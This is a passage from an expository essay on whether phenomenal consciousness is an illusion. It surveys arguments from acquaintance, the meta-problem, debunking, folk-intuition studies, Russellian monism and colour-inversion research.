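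Still, Loginov has found the weak point in Chalmers's argument, which is that "pain" can mean two things. If it means whatever is going on when people say something hurts, the first premise is certain, but illusionists will reject the second. If it means a state with a phenomenal feel, illusionists will accept the second premise and reject the first. To defend the first premise in this stronger sense, the realist has to explain how she knows that her pain has such a feel.

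### Acquaintance

Many realists answer that a person is acquainted with her own feelings, meaning that she is directly aware of a feeling just by having it. Seeing a tomato is different, because light from the tomato causes a brain state that represents it, and something can go wrong at any stage. According to Frankish, Chalmers holds that anyone who has a phenomenal property is automatically acquainted with it. Nida-Rümelin argues that if having a pain and being aware of it are the same thing, there is no gap in which an error could arise. In a lecture at Oxford, Strawson (2017) described conscious experience as "something we know with certainty to exist".

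Frankish argues that acquaintance of this kind could not affect what anyone thinks or says. Any causal process can go wrong, so infallible awareness can't depend on one. But a person can't think about her pain or tell a doctor about it unless her brain represents it, and, as with the reddish feel, the representation could be wrong. So even if she is infallibly acquainted with the pain, what she thinks and says about it could still be wrong. When a philosopher writes that he knows for certain that he has qualia, a representation in his brain leads him to write it, and would have done so even if the representation were false.

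This is a strong objection to using acquaintance as a proof, but it doesn't show that feelings themselves have no effects. A physicalist who thinks that a pain is a brain state can say that the pain causes the thought about it, even though the thought could be wrong. Frankish replies that a brain state affects thinking only through properties that correlate with what it represents, and that its other properties can only have other effects. The weight of a letter, for example, affects the postage but not what the reader learns from it. A realist can reply that this assumes all self-knowledge works through representation, which believers in acquaintance deny.

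Frankish raises two further difficulties. The first is that our reactions may affect how things feel. If disliking coffee changes its taste, as Chase's wife thought, then the taste depends on reactions that nobody claims to be acquainted with. A defender of acquaintance could say that the dislike changes only our judgment about the taste. But then we could regularly be wrong about what our experiences are like, which acquaintance was supposed to prevent. The second difficulty is about who is acquainted with the feeling. In cognitive science, information is available to a person when her brain represents it in a way that can guide thought and action. If acquaintance comes before all representation, it seems to need a subject that also comes before all representation. Frankish finds such a subject mysterious, though he doesn't claim the idea is incoherent.

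In his exchange with Dennett, Strawson cited Bertrand Russell's view that we know something fundamental about the nature of experience just by having it. Dennett rejected this claim of acquaintance, and compared people who rely on it to cancer patients who think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. They know how it seems to them, but that is no substitute for research. The comparison is unfair to Strawson, because a tumour can grow for years without anyone feeling it, while a pain that nobody feels is at least a very odd idea. Dennett made a better point when he allowed that people are directly acquainted with the *contents* of their experience. A woman looking at a tomato can say at once that it looks red, but it doesn't follow that she knows what kind of property of her experience lets her do so.

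Realists could give up the demand for certainty. Philip Goff, who thinks that consciousness is not physical in the usual sense, asked why feelings have to be certain to count as data. Scientists work with fallible data all the time. Frankish replied that only realists who treat feelings as beyond question need certainty, and that illusionists are willing to argue with anyone who doesn't. Giving up certainty may be the best course for realists. They could no longer claim that illusionism is refuted from the start, but they could still hold that being in pain is very strong evidence for feelings, and that illusionists haven't offered enough to outweigh it.

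### Who begs the question?

To beg the question is to assume what one is supposed to prove. Searle begs the question when he says Dennett denies the data, if the data include feelings in the sense Dennett disputes. His argument about appearance also begs the question if "seems" already means a felt seeming, as does Chalmers's argument if "pain" already means a state with a phenomenal feel. Block's distinction between two concepts does not beg the question, but inferring from it that there must be two things would.

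Illusionists are open to the same charge. If they assume that people can know their own minds only through representations, they have ruled out acquaintance without an argument. Frankish points out that scientists inspecting a brain from outside find nothing like a reddish feel, but a realist never expected them to. Dennett's policy of trying mundane explanations first is sensible for magic tricks, where everyone agrees on what the audience saw, but illusionists and realists disagree about what there is to explain about feelings.

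Starting from Schwitzgebel's definition by examples, which Frankish also accepts, avoids some of this. Both sides can then agree that people have pains, that they are extremely confident about them, and that this confidence needs explaining. They still disagree about how strong that confidence is as evidence. Nagel's 2017 review of Dennett in The New York Review of Books complains that he asks us "to turn our backs on what is glaringly obvious" for the sake of scientific materialism. Frankish, replying to Nida-Rümelin, says that a physicalist has to treat the sense of direct acquaintance as an illusion too, and that by this stage the two of them are "close to bedrock". An appeal to obviousness won't persuade an illusionist who thinks that brains like ours would find feelings obvious whether or not there were any. But illusionists have to support that claim about brains by explaining how a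 brain without feelings could become so sure that it had them.

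## Whether the illusion can be explained

To solve the illusion problem, an illusionist has to explain why people believe they have feelings in terms of things like representations, memories and dispositions to speak, without appealing to how vivid the illusion feels. The explanation also has to show why the belief is so hard to give up, since someone can accept every step of Dennett's case and still be just as sure of the pain the next time she stubs her toe. Finally, it has to explain how a brain could represent a property that nothing has ever had.

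### The meta-problem

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, argued that realists as well as illusionists need to solve a version of this problem. When a philosopher says "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", her lips and tongue move. If every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, some chain of events in her brain made her say it. The meta-problem is to explain why people think and say such things. Speaking is a function, so this is one of the easy problems, although nobody has solved it.

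Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for dispositions to judge that consciousness is hard to explain or not physical, that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, or that zombies are possible. A report such as "my knee hurts" doesn't express a problem intuition, because it doesn't suggest that anything about pain is odd.

He wants the explanation to be topic-neutral, meaning that it doesn't mention consciousness, qualia or anything of the kind. Otherwise a realist could say that consciousness seems puzzling because we have noticed that it is. That may be true, but we would then have to explain consciousness first, and the easy problem would become as hard as the hard one. A topic-neutral explanation needn't imply that consciousness does nothing. We can explain how someone does long division by listing the steps, without mentioning the neurons that carry them out.

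Realists need this explanation because they think that people talk about consciousness at least partly because they are conscious. If some mechanism is the basis of feelings, it should also help to explain why people talk about feelings as they do. Global workspace theory may explain part of this, since people can report only what is widely available in the brain, but it doesn't explain why they find consciousness puzzling. Integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on how far a system's parts affect one another as a whole, has more trouble. The theory implies that a computer simulation of a person could have no integrated information and so no consciousness. Yet the simulation would say everything the person says, including that consciousness is a mystery. Chalmers concludes that integrated information seems to play no essential part in explaining such remarks, though he regards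 this as a challenge to the theory and not a refutation.

### The debunking argument

Chalmers is not an illusionist, although he says he would be one if he were a materialist. He thinks the best arguments for illusionism depend on solving the meta-problem without consciousness. They resemble a familiar argument about religion. If psychologists could fully explain why people believe in gods without supposing that there are any, the fact that people believe in them would be a poor reason to think that gods exist. Chalmers sets out the argument about consciousness like this:

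1. Some correct explanation of why we believe what we do about consciousness is independent of consciousness itself.
2. If an explanation of that kind exists, we have no justification for holding those beliefs.

Therefore our beliefs about consciousness are not justified. This doesn't establish illusionism, because an unjustified belief can be true. But anyone who accepts the conclusion has little reason to keep believing in feelings.

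Nobody has found the explanation yet, so the claim that there is one is partly a prediction about future science. Most physicalists would accept it, and so would many dualists, provided that "independent" means only that the explanation doesn't mention consciousness. But in that sense, a belief can have an independent explanation and still be justified. A neuroscientist could explain a person's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing her brain, without mentioning the table. The belief is still justified, because the table caused the brain activity. Similarly, a physicist could describe everything in the room as particles without using the word "table", but some of those particles would make up the table.

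The explanation would threaten our beliefs about consciousness only if it were independent of consciousness in a stronger sense. Consciousness would have to cause none of the processes the explanation describes, and none of those processes could make up consciousness or consist of it. A solution to the meta-problem doesn't guarantee this kind of independence.

Physicalist realists can therefore give a simple answer. If a pain is a brain state, a neuroscientist who traces the belief in pain back to that brain state has traced it back to the pain, even if she doesn't call it that. Papineau, in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), holds that orthodox physicalism already has a natural solution and that Chalmers fails to appreciate it. An illusionist will object that the brain state would have caused the same belief whether or not it had a felt quality. But the physicalist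 denies that the state could have lacked that quality, just as water couldn't have lacked hydrogen. The debunking argument doesn't refute her, but she still needs another reason to think that the brain state and the feeling are the same thing, because people would be convinced they have feelings either way.

Dualists find this challenge harder to answer, but Chalmers offers them several replies. One is that our acquaintance with feelings justifies our beliefs about them, rather than how those beliefs were caused. Another is that a belief about a pain partly consists of the pain, so an explanation that leaves out consciousness explains only the words and dispositions that go with the belief, not the belief itself. He is also attracted to the idea that consciousness carries out the processes that lead us to talk about it, as neurons carry out the steps of a calculation.

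He admits that these replies leave some discomfort. If zombies are possible, the same pattern of causes could have produced everything we say about feelings in a world without feelings. There might also be a world in which people scream and beg for painkillers while feeling pleasure. It then looks like luck that what we say matches what we feel. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in 2008 to the view that feelings have no effects. He argued that, on this view, Chalmers's fingers type papers about consciousness for no valid reason, and the papers turn out to be right "by a separate and additional miracle".

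A realist could remove the luck by arguing that only feelings could play these causal roles. Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that feelings are causal powers by nature. In a strong version of her view, nothing but pain could do what pain does. But a zombie is a creature in which something else does exactly what pain does, so a dualist who adopts the strong version can no longer use zombies to argue against physicalism.

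Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks realists what could justify their confidence once science has explained away all their intuitions. He calls this the hard meta-problem and thinks any answer would require heavy-duty metaphysics. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, expects no progress from this approach. He argues that each of the main positions can account for what people say about consciousness, and that we can't tell which account is correct without first assuming one of the positions.

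White may be too pessimistic. If engineers built a machine that everyone agreed had no feelings, and it came to believe that it had them for the same reasons we do, our own conviction would look like weaker evidence that we have feelings. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have written a small program of this general kind. It uses a theorem prover, software that draws logical conclusions from premises, to produce simple reports that resemble human reports about experience in some respects. Chalmers notes that most people would deny that something so simple is conscious, but the program is also far too simple to show that human beliefs about experience arise in the same way.

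### Representing what nothing has

Balog asks how anyone could have the idea of a reddish feel if nothing has ever had one. The question is hardest for philosophers who think that a brain state represents red surfaces because red surfaces normally cause it. Frankish accepts that illusionists have to explain in broadly functional terms what introspective states represent. Roughly, a state could represent a simple and private quality by leading the person to think and act as if she had one. She would judge that it had no parts, fail to describe it, and assume that nobody else could observe it. A child's idea of Father Christmas likewise depends on what she expects of him, and doesn't require him to exist.

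This explains how a representation can be about something unreal, but not why a brain would need such a representation. Colour vision suggests a reason. The visual system has to keep track of which surfaces look alike, but it has no access to the physics of how they reflect light. It can do this with three scales, for red to green, blue to yellow, and brightness. Each surface gets a position on the scales, and surfaces with the same position seem to share a simple quality. The system works equally well if no surface has any such quality. The philosopher Richard Hall calls these qualities "dummy properties".

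A brain also has to keep track of which of its own states are alike, and it has just as little information about their physics. It might therefore represent them as having simple qualities too, which is how Pereboom's comparison with colour would work. Chalmers finds this promising and suggests that the brain may also represent a simple relation to these qualities. When someone sees a tomato, a complicated process connects the tomato to her brain, but her brain may represent only that she is *aware* of redness. Chalmers concedes that this is closer to a careful description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

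His main test for such proposals is whether they also apply to beliefs. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France can say so without knowing how her brain stores that belief. Yet hardly anyone finds it baffling that a brain could have a belief about Paris. So the fact that introspection doesn't show us how the brain works can't fully explain why feelings seem mysterious.

This is a problem for an early proposal by David Armstrong. In a stage trick, a woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head, and the audience seems to see that she has no head. Armstrong thought we make the same mistake about experience, moving from "I don't notice that this is a brain process" to "I notice that this isn't a brain process". But we often see people whose heads are hidden, and we don't take them to be headless. Something more is needed to explain why we make this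 mistake about feelings and not about beliefs.

Kammerer's *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?* distinguishes two kinds of illusion. The headless woman trick is a "sparse" illusion, because what the audience sees is incomplete rather than wrong, and someone who knows the trick can avoid concluding that the woman has no head. The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, is "rich", because vision itself represents the lines wrongly and continues to do so whatever the viewer knows. Kammerer classes Graziano's theory, in which the brain has only a sketch of its own attention, as a sparse-illusion view, and Pereboom's as a rich one. People's stubborn belief in feelings fits a rich illusion better. If they were only drawing a careless conclusion from an incomplete picture, we would expect more philosophers to have learned not to draw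 it.

### Kammerer's difficulty

Even a rich illusion is usually easy to understand. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can say that they look unequal but are equal.

Kammerer, himself an illusionist, argues in *Can you believe it?* that the supposed illusion of feelings is different from other illusions. He is sure that he has two hands, and it would take a great deal of evidence to change his mind. But he can easily imagine being wrong, because he might be dreaming, or hallucinating after losing both arms. When he looks at a friend's red dress, he tries to suppose that he only seems to be having an experience of red. He can't clearly imagine this, because when he thinks of how things seem to him, that already appears to be the experience.

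Kammerer's "illusion meta-problem" is to explain why illusionism is so hard to accept. He doesn't think it is enough to say that the belief in feelings is very strong, since his belief in his hands is very strong too. Graziano compared the resistance to illusionism with the resistance to Newton's discovery that white light is a mixture of colours, but people who rejected Newton's theory could still understand what it would mean for it to be true. The lack of a detailed alternative doesn't fully explain the difficulty either. Before mathematicians developed other geometries, nobody could describe a physical space that broke Euclid's rules, yet Kant could still suggest that those rules describe how things appear to us and perhaps not how they are in themselves.

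Some mistakes about experience are easy to imagine. In one example, a student fraternity blindfolds a newcomer and tells him they are about to cut his throat with a razor. He feels something on his throat and judges that he is in pain, then realises that he is only feeling the cold of an icicle. We can understand how fear made him misjudge the sensation. It is much harder to imagine that it seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain, although he never was.

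Searle took the lack of any gap between appearance and reality as a reason to reject illusionism. Kammerer tries to explain why we can't imagine a gap even though there is one. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, he proposes that people have an inborn system for understanding minds, which supplies the concept of an experience. The concept of an experience of red is a hybrid of the kind Frankish also suggested. One part is the ordinary concept of red, which we learn from red things. The other is a general concept of experience, which works by the rule that a thing appears to someone when she is in whichever of her possible inner states resembles it most.

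If a red rose appears to Julie, then by the rule she is in the inner state that most resembles a red rose, which we call an experience of a red rose. She could be in the same state if there were no rose, so the concept allows for ordinary illusions. If it appears to Julie that she is *having* an experience of a red rose, then by the same rule she must be in the inner state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. Nothing resembles a thing more than the thing itself, so that state must be an experience of a red rose. An experience can therefore never merely appear to exist.

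Kammerer thinks this rule is built into how we think about minds but is false, because no brain state makes things appear by resembling them. We can avoid the contradiction by using "appear" to mean a momentary disposition to believe something, which our other beliefs can't remove. In this sense, experiences can appear to exist without existing. Illusionism would still be hard to believe, but no harder to understand than the claim that objects have no colours.

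This is the only one of these proposals that explains why feelings are harder to doubt than everything else. But Kammerer offers no direct evidence that people use such a rule, and presents the theory only as a possible explanation of the difficulty. He points out that philosophers since Aristotle and Epicurus have thought perceptions resemble their objects. The rule is plausible for seeing a rose, but less so for a headache, since it is unclear what a headache would resemble.

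An earlier version of the theory relied on the concept of an illusion. Chalmers further objected that people also resist the plain statement that nobody has conscious experiences, which doesn't use that concept. His objection applies to the newer version too, because the statement doesn't mention appearances either. Kammerer could reply that anyone who hears the statement immediately considers how things appear to her, so the rule still applies. A realist, meanwhile, can accept that our concept of experience rules out false appearances and say that the concept is right. Kammerer agrees that his account of the concept is neutral between realism and illusionism, so he needs other arguments to show that nothing fits the concept.

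### Certainty and integrated information

Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson start from the Bayesian theory that the brain is a predictor, which Dennett also used. They propose that the brain treats some intermediate conclusions, between raw sensory signals and full conclusions about the world, as especially certain. For example, a brain might be very confident that something round and red is in view but less confident that it is a tomato, since it might be a plastic one. A creature that noticed this difference could come to think of its experiences as a separate realm that it knew better than the outside world. Closer to Truth's *meta problem of consciousness* reproduces their summary.

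The proposal passes Chalmers's test, because the belief that Paris is the capital of France doesn't lie midway between the senses and the world. It also helps to explain why feelings seem more certain than physical objects. But certainty doesn't normally make things seem mysterious. People are certain that two and two make four without concluding that arithmetic has a private feel. So the proposal still needs something like dummy properties to explain why the middle layer seems to contain qualities missing from physics.

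In *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, McQueen (2019) tries to say what introspection gets right. Integrated information theory measures a system's integration with a number called Φ (phi). McQueen illustrates it with two neurons, A and B, each of which copies the other's state at every step. The pair has four possible states. If A is on and B is off, at the next step A must be off and B on. The present state therefore narrows four possible next states to one, which is two bits of information (log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2). Without the connections, we couldn't predict anything about either neuron's next state from its present one. All the information depends on the connections, so Φ = 2 − (0 + 0) = 2.

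Supporters of the theory take Φ to measure how much phenomenal consciousness a system has. This implies that a flat grid of identical logic gates, the simple switches in a computer, could be more conscious than a human. McQueen proposes instead that there is no phenomenal consciousness, and that our concept of it is a partly accurate representation of integrated information in the brain. The grid then has a high Φ but no feelings, which is much easier to accept. The proposal also explains why neuroscientists seem to find stable physical correlates for feelings if feelings don't exist, a question other illusionists tend to neglect. McQueen can say that researchers have been measuring the real property that introspection distorts, although he acknowledges that critics have challenged the evidence for a link with Φ.

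The simulated person is a difficulty for McQueen as well. She would have no integrated information (Φ) but would believe in feelings as firmly as we do. The computation she shares with us seems to explain this belief better than Φ does. McQueen could say that her concept represents something different from ours, but he would still have to explain why integrated information leads us to believe in simple, private qualities.

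### What people without philosophical training think

All these theories would be answering the wrong question if hardly anyone outside philosophy found consciousness puzzling. Chalmers assumes that problem intuitions are widespread, or at least have a widespread basis, but he accepts that experiments could prove him wrong. He notes that psychologists had done surprisingly little work on the question.

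One experiment suggests that many people don't think in terms of qualia. In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported that people without philosophical training were much more willing to say that a robot sees red than that it feels pain. Philosophers treat both as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so someone with that concept should give the same answer about both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people have no single category for both. Chalmers, who had predicted this difference in 1996, replies that "see" has two meanings, and in one of them a robot sees red if it detects red things. "Feel pain" more strongly suggests a feeling. If he is right, people may have the idea of a felt quality but not have applied it to the robot's vision.

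In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended this work with a cross-cultural study. They argue that the evidence already casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that "we" think there is a problem of consciousness. Other findings favour Chalmers. In a 2018 study, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people which phenomena are hard for science to explain. People judged phenomena harder to explain when they were tied to subjective experience, or to what a person can know only about herself. But judging that something is relatively hard for science to explain is much weaker than judging that no account of the brain's functions could ever explain it.

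There is more evidence about whether people think minds are separate from bodies. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (Berent, 2023) reviews studies of adults and children, including members of small-scale societies. When asked which of a person's traits would survive death, people more often choose mental traits, especially knowledge and beliefs. When told about an exact replica of someone's body, people think these same traits are the least likely to be copied. Some cross-cultural work also suggests that people don't simply learn this dualism from their culture. However, most such studies test whether people think a self or its traits could leave the body, not whether they think a brain could produce feelings.

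Berent's own experiments concern a story by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees colour for the first time, she seems to gain something new. Dualists often take this to suggest that colour experience is more than physical. Berent reasoned that if people's intuitions reflect such a fact, the experience should strike them as important because it seems non-physical. She predicted instead that it would strike them as important because it seems bodily. People tend to locate someone's essence in the body, so an experience should seem to change a person deeply only if it seems to involve her body. Seeing obviously involves the eyes, whereas knowledge seems separate from the body.

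In five experiments, Berent compared perceptual experiences, such as seeing colour, with conscious knowledge. Participants judged whether gaining each would transform a person and whether it would "show up" in that person's brain. They considered an experience transformative only when it seemed anchored in the body, and the more bodily it seemed, the more transformative they judged it. They also thought that gaining such an experience would change the body. Their judgements of transformation correlated with how dualist their intuitions were in general.

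These results make it less likely that most people are struck by Mary's story because they sense that colour experience is non-physical. But the results don't explain the hard problem as Chalmers states it. He can agree that seeing red would show up on a brain scan, because he thinks feelings accompany brain processes. His question is whether the scan would reveal everything about the experience, and participants who expected the experience to show up could still have thought it wouldn't. An experience can also transform someone without being hard to explain, as a religious conversion might. Berent notes that the link she draws between dualism and people's reactions to Mary goes beyond what Chalmers claimed, and that her results can't settle whether consciousness is physical.

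Her findings also fit awkwardly with Chalmers's test. In the studies she reviews, people see knowledge and beliefs as less bodily than perceptions. But Chalmers observes that beliefs hardly seem mysterious and that the acute puzzle is about sensations. If ordinary dualism caused the hard problem on its own, one would expect people to find a belief about Paris more baffling than the smell of coffee. So the hard problem probably has a further source, which could be a feature of introspection, the special character of feelings, or training in philosophy.

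Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers, thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some people lack problem intuitions entirely. Illusionists such as Pereboom would find this hard to explain, because they trace the illusion to the way human introspection works, and an illusion with that source should affect nearly everyone. It would fit better with the view that the illusion comes from bad theorising, as Dennett held in 1993. Realists could no longer claim that anyone who attends to her experience can see that it poses a special problem, but they could still say that people feel pain without finding it puzzling, just as people fell to the ground for millennia without finding gravity puzzling.

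If nearly everyone had the intuitions, illusionists could attribute them to a built-in feature of the brain, and realists to feelings that everyone has. Studies of how common the intuitions are can therefore rule out some explanations on each side, but they can't show which side is right. Even if only a minority have the intuitions, illusionists will still have to explain how that minority came to be so sure.

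## Whether feelings have an intrinsic nature that science leaves out

Some realists argue that even if illusionists explained everything people believe about their feelings, the explanation would leave out the feelings themselves. They think that scientists in every field describe only what things do and how they relate to one another, and that a feeling also has an intrinsic nature. If they are right, illusionists have mistaken a limit of scientific description for evidence that feelings don't exist.

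### What physics doesn't describe

Physicists explain mass by describing what it does. An object with more mass takes more force to accelerate and attracts other objects more strongly. Charge, likewise, makes particles tend to move towards or away from one another. These descriptions mention forces and other particles, which physicists also describe by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* quotes Bertrand Russell, who said that physics gives us equations for how things change but no account of "what it is that changes". In 1928 the astronomer Arthur Eddington called what is missing the "intrinsic nature" of things.

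Philosophers have built an argument about feelings on this idea:

1. Physicists describe only structure and dynamics, meaning how things relate to one another in space and time and how those relations change.
2. From facts about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics.
3. Some facts about feelings are not facts about structure and dynamics.

Therefore we can't deduce all the facts about feelings from physics. Neuroscience doesn't help, because a description of cells and the signals between them is also a description of structure and dynamics.

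Shape seems to be a counterexample to the first premise, because physicists can describe a ball as round, and a ball is round in itself. Derk Pereboom answers by distinguishing two kinds of intrinsic property. The ball is round only because of the distances between its parts, so its roundness is "relatively" intrinsic. An "absolutely" intrinsic property would not depend on any relations, even those between a thing's own parts. The first premise then means that physicists never describe absolutely intrinsic properties.

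Even so, there may be no such properties. Some philosophers of physics think the world consists entirely of structure. Others find it hard to believe that relations could exist without things to relate. Illusionists usually deny the third premise. Physicalists who think we have special concepts for our own experiences can accept the conclusion, because they don't think a fact has to be deducible from physics to be physical.

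### Experience as the nature of matter

Russell thought we know our own perceptions, which are part of the physical world, in more than this abstract way. This suggests that experience might be the intrinsic nature that physicists leave out. Philosophers call this family of views Russellian monism, although Howell (2014) notes it is unclear whether Russell ever held one.

Galen Strawson and Philip Goff hold a panpsychist version, in which the intrinsic nature of basic physical things is a kind of experience. Any experience an electron has might be nothing like ours, and they don't think it has toothache or sees red. Goff has also defended the idea that the basic subject of experience is the universe as a whole. Other Russellian monists say that the basic properties feel like nothing on their own but make up feelings when arranged in the right way. This avoids giving feelings to electrons,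 but nobody can describe the basic properties.

Many dualists think that feelings appear only when matter becomes complex enough, and they struggle to explain how feelings could cause physical movements such as speech. Russellian monists say that feelings, or the properties that make them up, are what has mass and charge and exerts physical forces, so they don't need to add a new force to the brain. But they have to explain how countless tiny experiences could combine into one person's headache.

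In *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?*, Goff (2014) wrote that he and Frankish agree that no neuroscientific theory will explain why the brain has an inner life with phenomenal properties. Frankish concludes that the brain has no such inner life, while Goff concludes that we need to look beyond neuroscience.

Goff argues that physical scientists have succeeded since Galileo because they stopped trying to say what matter is and described only what it does. If the throbbing pain in his knee is part of the intrinsic nature of his brain, neuroscientists could never have expected to find it, so their failure to find it is no reason to think that it is unreal. Goff concludes that the motivation for illusionism "is itself an illusion".

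Replying to a later paper by Goff, Frankish conceded that Russellian monism is consistent with science. But he called it a "fifth wheel" because it predicts nothing about how any physical system will behave. Its data are moments of introspection, and people cannot compare these with anyone else's, or reliably with their own from a year earlier. Frankish would consider it only if all attempts at an ordinary scientific explanation had failed.

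Goff answers one argument for illusionism, that feelings can't be real because scientists find no place for them, but his reply doesn't answer the debunking argument. When Goff writes that his knee hurts, his fingers move because of events in his nerves and muscles. A physicist could in principle trace those events by describing only what each one does, without mentioning their intrinsic nature.

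Goff can reply that this nature is still involved, because something must do the causing. Similarly, physical chess pieces must be made of something, but nobody could tell from a record of the moves whether they were wooden or ivory. If some other intrinsic nature had played the same part in Goff's brain, he would have written the same words about his knee, so his words are poor evidence about which nature his brain has. Mørch's idea that only pain could do what pain does would avoid this problem, but someone who accepts it can't also say that a zombie is possible. Without that idea, Goff has to say that his evidence is the pain itself, and that he is acquainted with it in a way his words can't convey.

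### Swapping colours

Colours let us ask more precisely what a description of structure leaves out. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of colours look and draw a map, called a quality space, in which colours that look more alike are closer together. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) notes that the map of hues is a ring, whereas wavelengths of light form a line. So the map isn't simply a copy of the physics of light. Some philosophers think an experience of red is best understood through its relations to other experiences, including its place on such a map.

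An invented example with four colours shows why others disagree. Red, yellow, green and blue form a ring in that order, and each pair is rated for how different the two colours look, with 0 meaning identical. Neighbours are rated 5 and opposites 8. Ann sees colours in the usual way. Ben has had the opposite experiences since birth, so tomatoes look to him the way grass looks to Ann, and lemons the way the sky looks to her.

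| Objects | Ann's experiences | Ben's experiences | Difference rating from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato and lemon | Red and yellow | Green and blue | 5 |
| Lemon and grass | Yellow and green | Blue and red | 5 |
| Grass and sky | Green and blue | Red and yellow | 5 |
| Sky and tomato | Blue and red | Yellow and green | 5 |
| Tomato and grass | Red and green | Green and red | 8 |
| Lemon and sky | Yellow and blue | Blue and yellow | 8 |

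Ben learned his colour words from the same objects as Ann, so he also calls tomatoes "red". Nobody could discover the swap from what he says about these colours.

Some swaps would change the ratings. If Ben had only red and yellow swapped, a tomato and a lawn would look yellow and green to him, and he would rate the difference 5 instead of 8. Of the 24 ways to match the four experiences with the four objects, eight, including Ann's, leave all the ratings unchanged. Each colour has the same relations to the rest, with two others at a distance of 5 and one at 8, so someone who had the ratings without the labels couldn't work out which colour was red. If the ratings were all there was to colour experience, Ann's experience of a tomato would be the same as Ben's. A purely relational account therefore seems to leave out which quality is in which position.

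John Locke described a similar case in 1689. He imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's, and he thought nobody could ever find out.

### The irregular shape of colour space

Human colour vision is much less regular than in the example. Colours differ in lightness and saturation (vividness) as well as in hue, and the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, Ben would therefore reveal the swap by judging that the most vivid colours he calls "blue" are lighter than the most vivid ones he calls "yellow". People can also distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Ben would see some bluish reds as a single yellowish green, so he couldn't tell them apart, though Ann could.

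The psychologist Stephen Palmer looked for swaps that avoid the problem with light yellows and found three. One reverses red and green, another reverses both blue and yellow and black and white, and the last reverses all three pairs. But other irregularities count against these swaps. The uneven number of steps between hues would expose a swap of red and green. Dark yellow is brown, which looks different in colour from yellow, whereas dark blue still looks blue. Pale bluish red is pink, but pale greenish yellow looks much like vivid greenish yellow. *Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that there seem to be enough irregularities to rule out any systematic swap.

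People also react differently to different colours. They find red warm and blue cool, perhaps not only because they have learned to associate red with fire and blue with ice. If finding red warm is part of what it is like to see red, Ben, who sees lawns as red, would find them warm. To keep the swap undetectable, its defender has to suppose that Ben's reactions are swapped too, so that he reacts to tomatoes as Ann does while still seeing them as green. Dennett would deny that Ben could still see them as green after this change, for the reason Mr Clapgras's story was meant to show.

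A large experiment shows how irregular colour space is. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. They repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 typical viewers, and a computer matched one group's colours to the other's using only the ratings within each group, without labels. The top match was correct 51% of the time on average, compared with about 1% by chance, and the correct colour was among the top five matches 94% of the time. The method failed to align the colour-blind participants with the typical ones. With the four invented colours, it would have had no basis for matching red with red rather than with green.

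If Ben had a perfectly hidden swap, he would give the same ratings as Ann, so no such study could detect it. Some people nevertheless took the study as evidence that we all see the same colours. Kawakita and colleagues themselves say that matching structures are necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same qualia. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, adds that large language models can match the similarity ratings of ordinary viewers, and that it doesn't follow that they experience colour. The study also compared groups rather than individuals, since each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs.

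In this debate, a swap is "detectable" if it would make any difference, however small, to what a person is disposed to do, even if nobody notices it. Such a swap doesn't threaten a relational account, because it would change some of the relations. A swap that changed none of them would be a threat, but there is probably no such swap for ordinary human colour vision.

Defenders of inverted colours have therefore turned to other creatures. Sydney Shoemaker suggested someone who sees only black, white and grey, for whom the whole scale could be reversed. Ned Block argued that the mere possibility of a creature with a regular colour space would refute the view that an experience's function determines how it feels. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that every possible quality space must be irregular, which would make these creatures impossible too.

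*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) distinguishes swapping two colours within an experience from replacing them with others. The irregular shape of colour space limits the ways of rearranging our colours, but it doesn't rule out a person whose colours are all unfamiliar to us yet form the same irregular pattern and prompt the same reactions. A realist may find such a person easy to imagine, while a relationalist will ask what could be unfamiliar about colours that match ours in every relation. No facts about colour space will decide between them.

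Supporters of integrated information theory reject the choice between quality and structure. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, hold that "all quality is structure", by which they mean the structure within a single experience, regardless of how it compares with others. The visual field, for example, feels extended, and they think we can describe this feeling by introspecting its parts and the relations between them. If they are right, an experience has an intrinsic nature that scientists could describe. Colours are difficult for them because people who introspect redness can't find any parts in it. Hendren and colleagues hope similarity ratings will provide clues to its hidden structure.

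### Mary's first sight of red

In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary is a colour scientist in a black-and-white room who learns physics and physiology from television lectures. The lectures would cover the irregular map of colours and everything people are disposed to do when they see red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would still learn something about experience on first seeing red. He concluded that she hadn't known everything, although she had all the physical information, and that physicalism is therefore false.

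C. D. Broad had told a similar story in 1925 about an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could perceive the structure of atoms. Broad thought the archangel could predict how ammonia would affect a human nose and nerves, but not what it would smell like.

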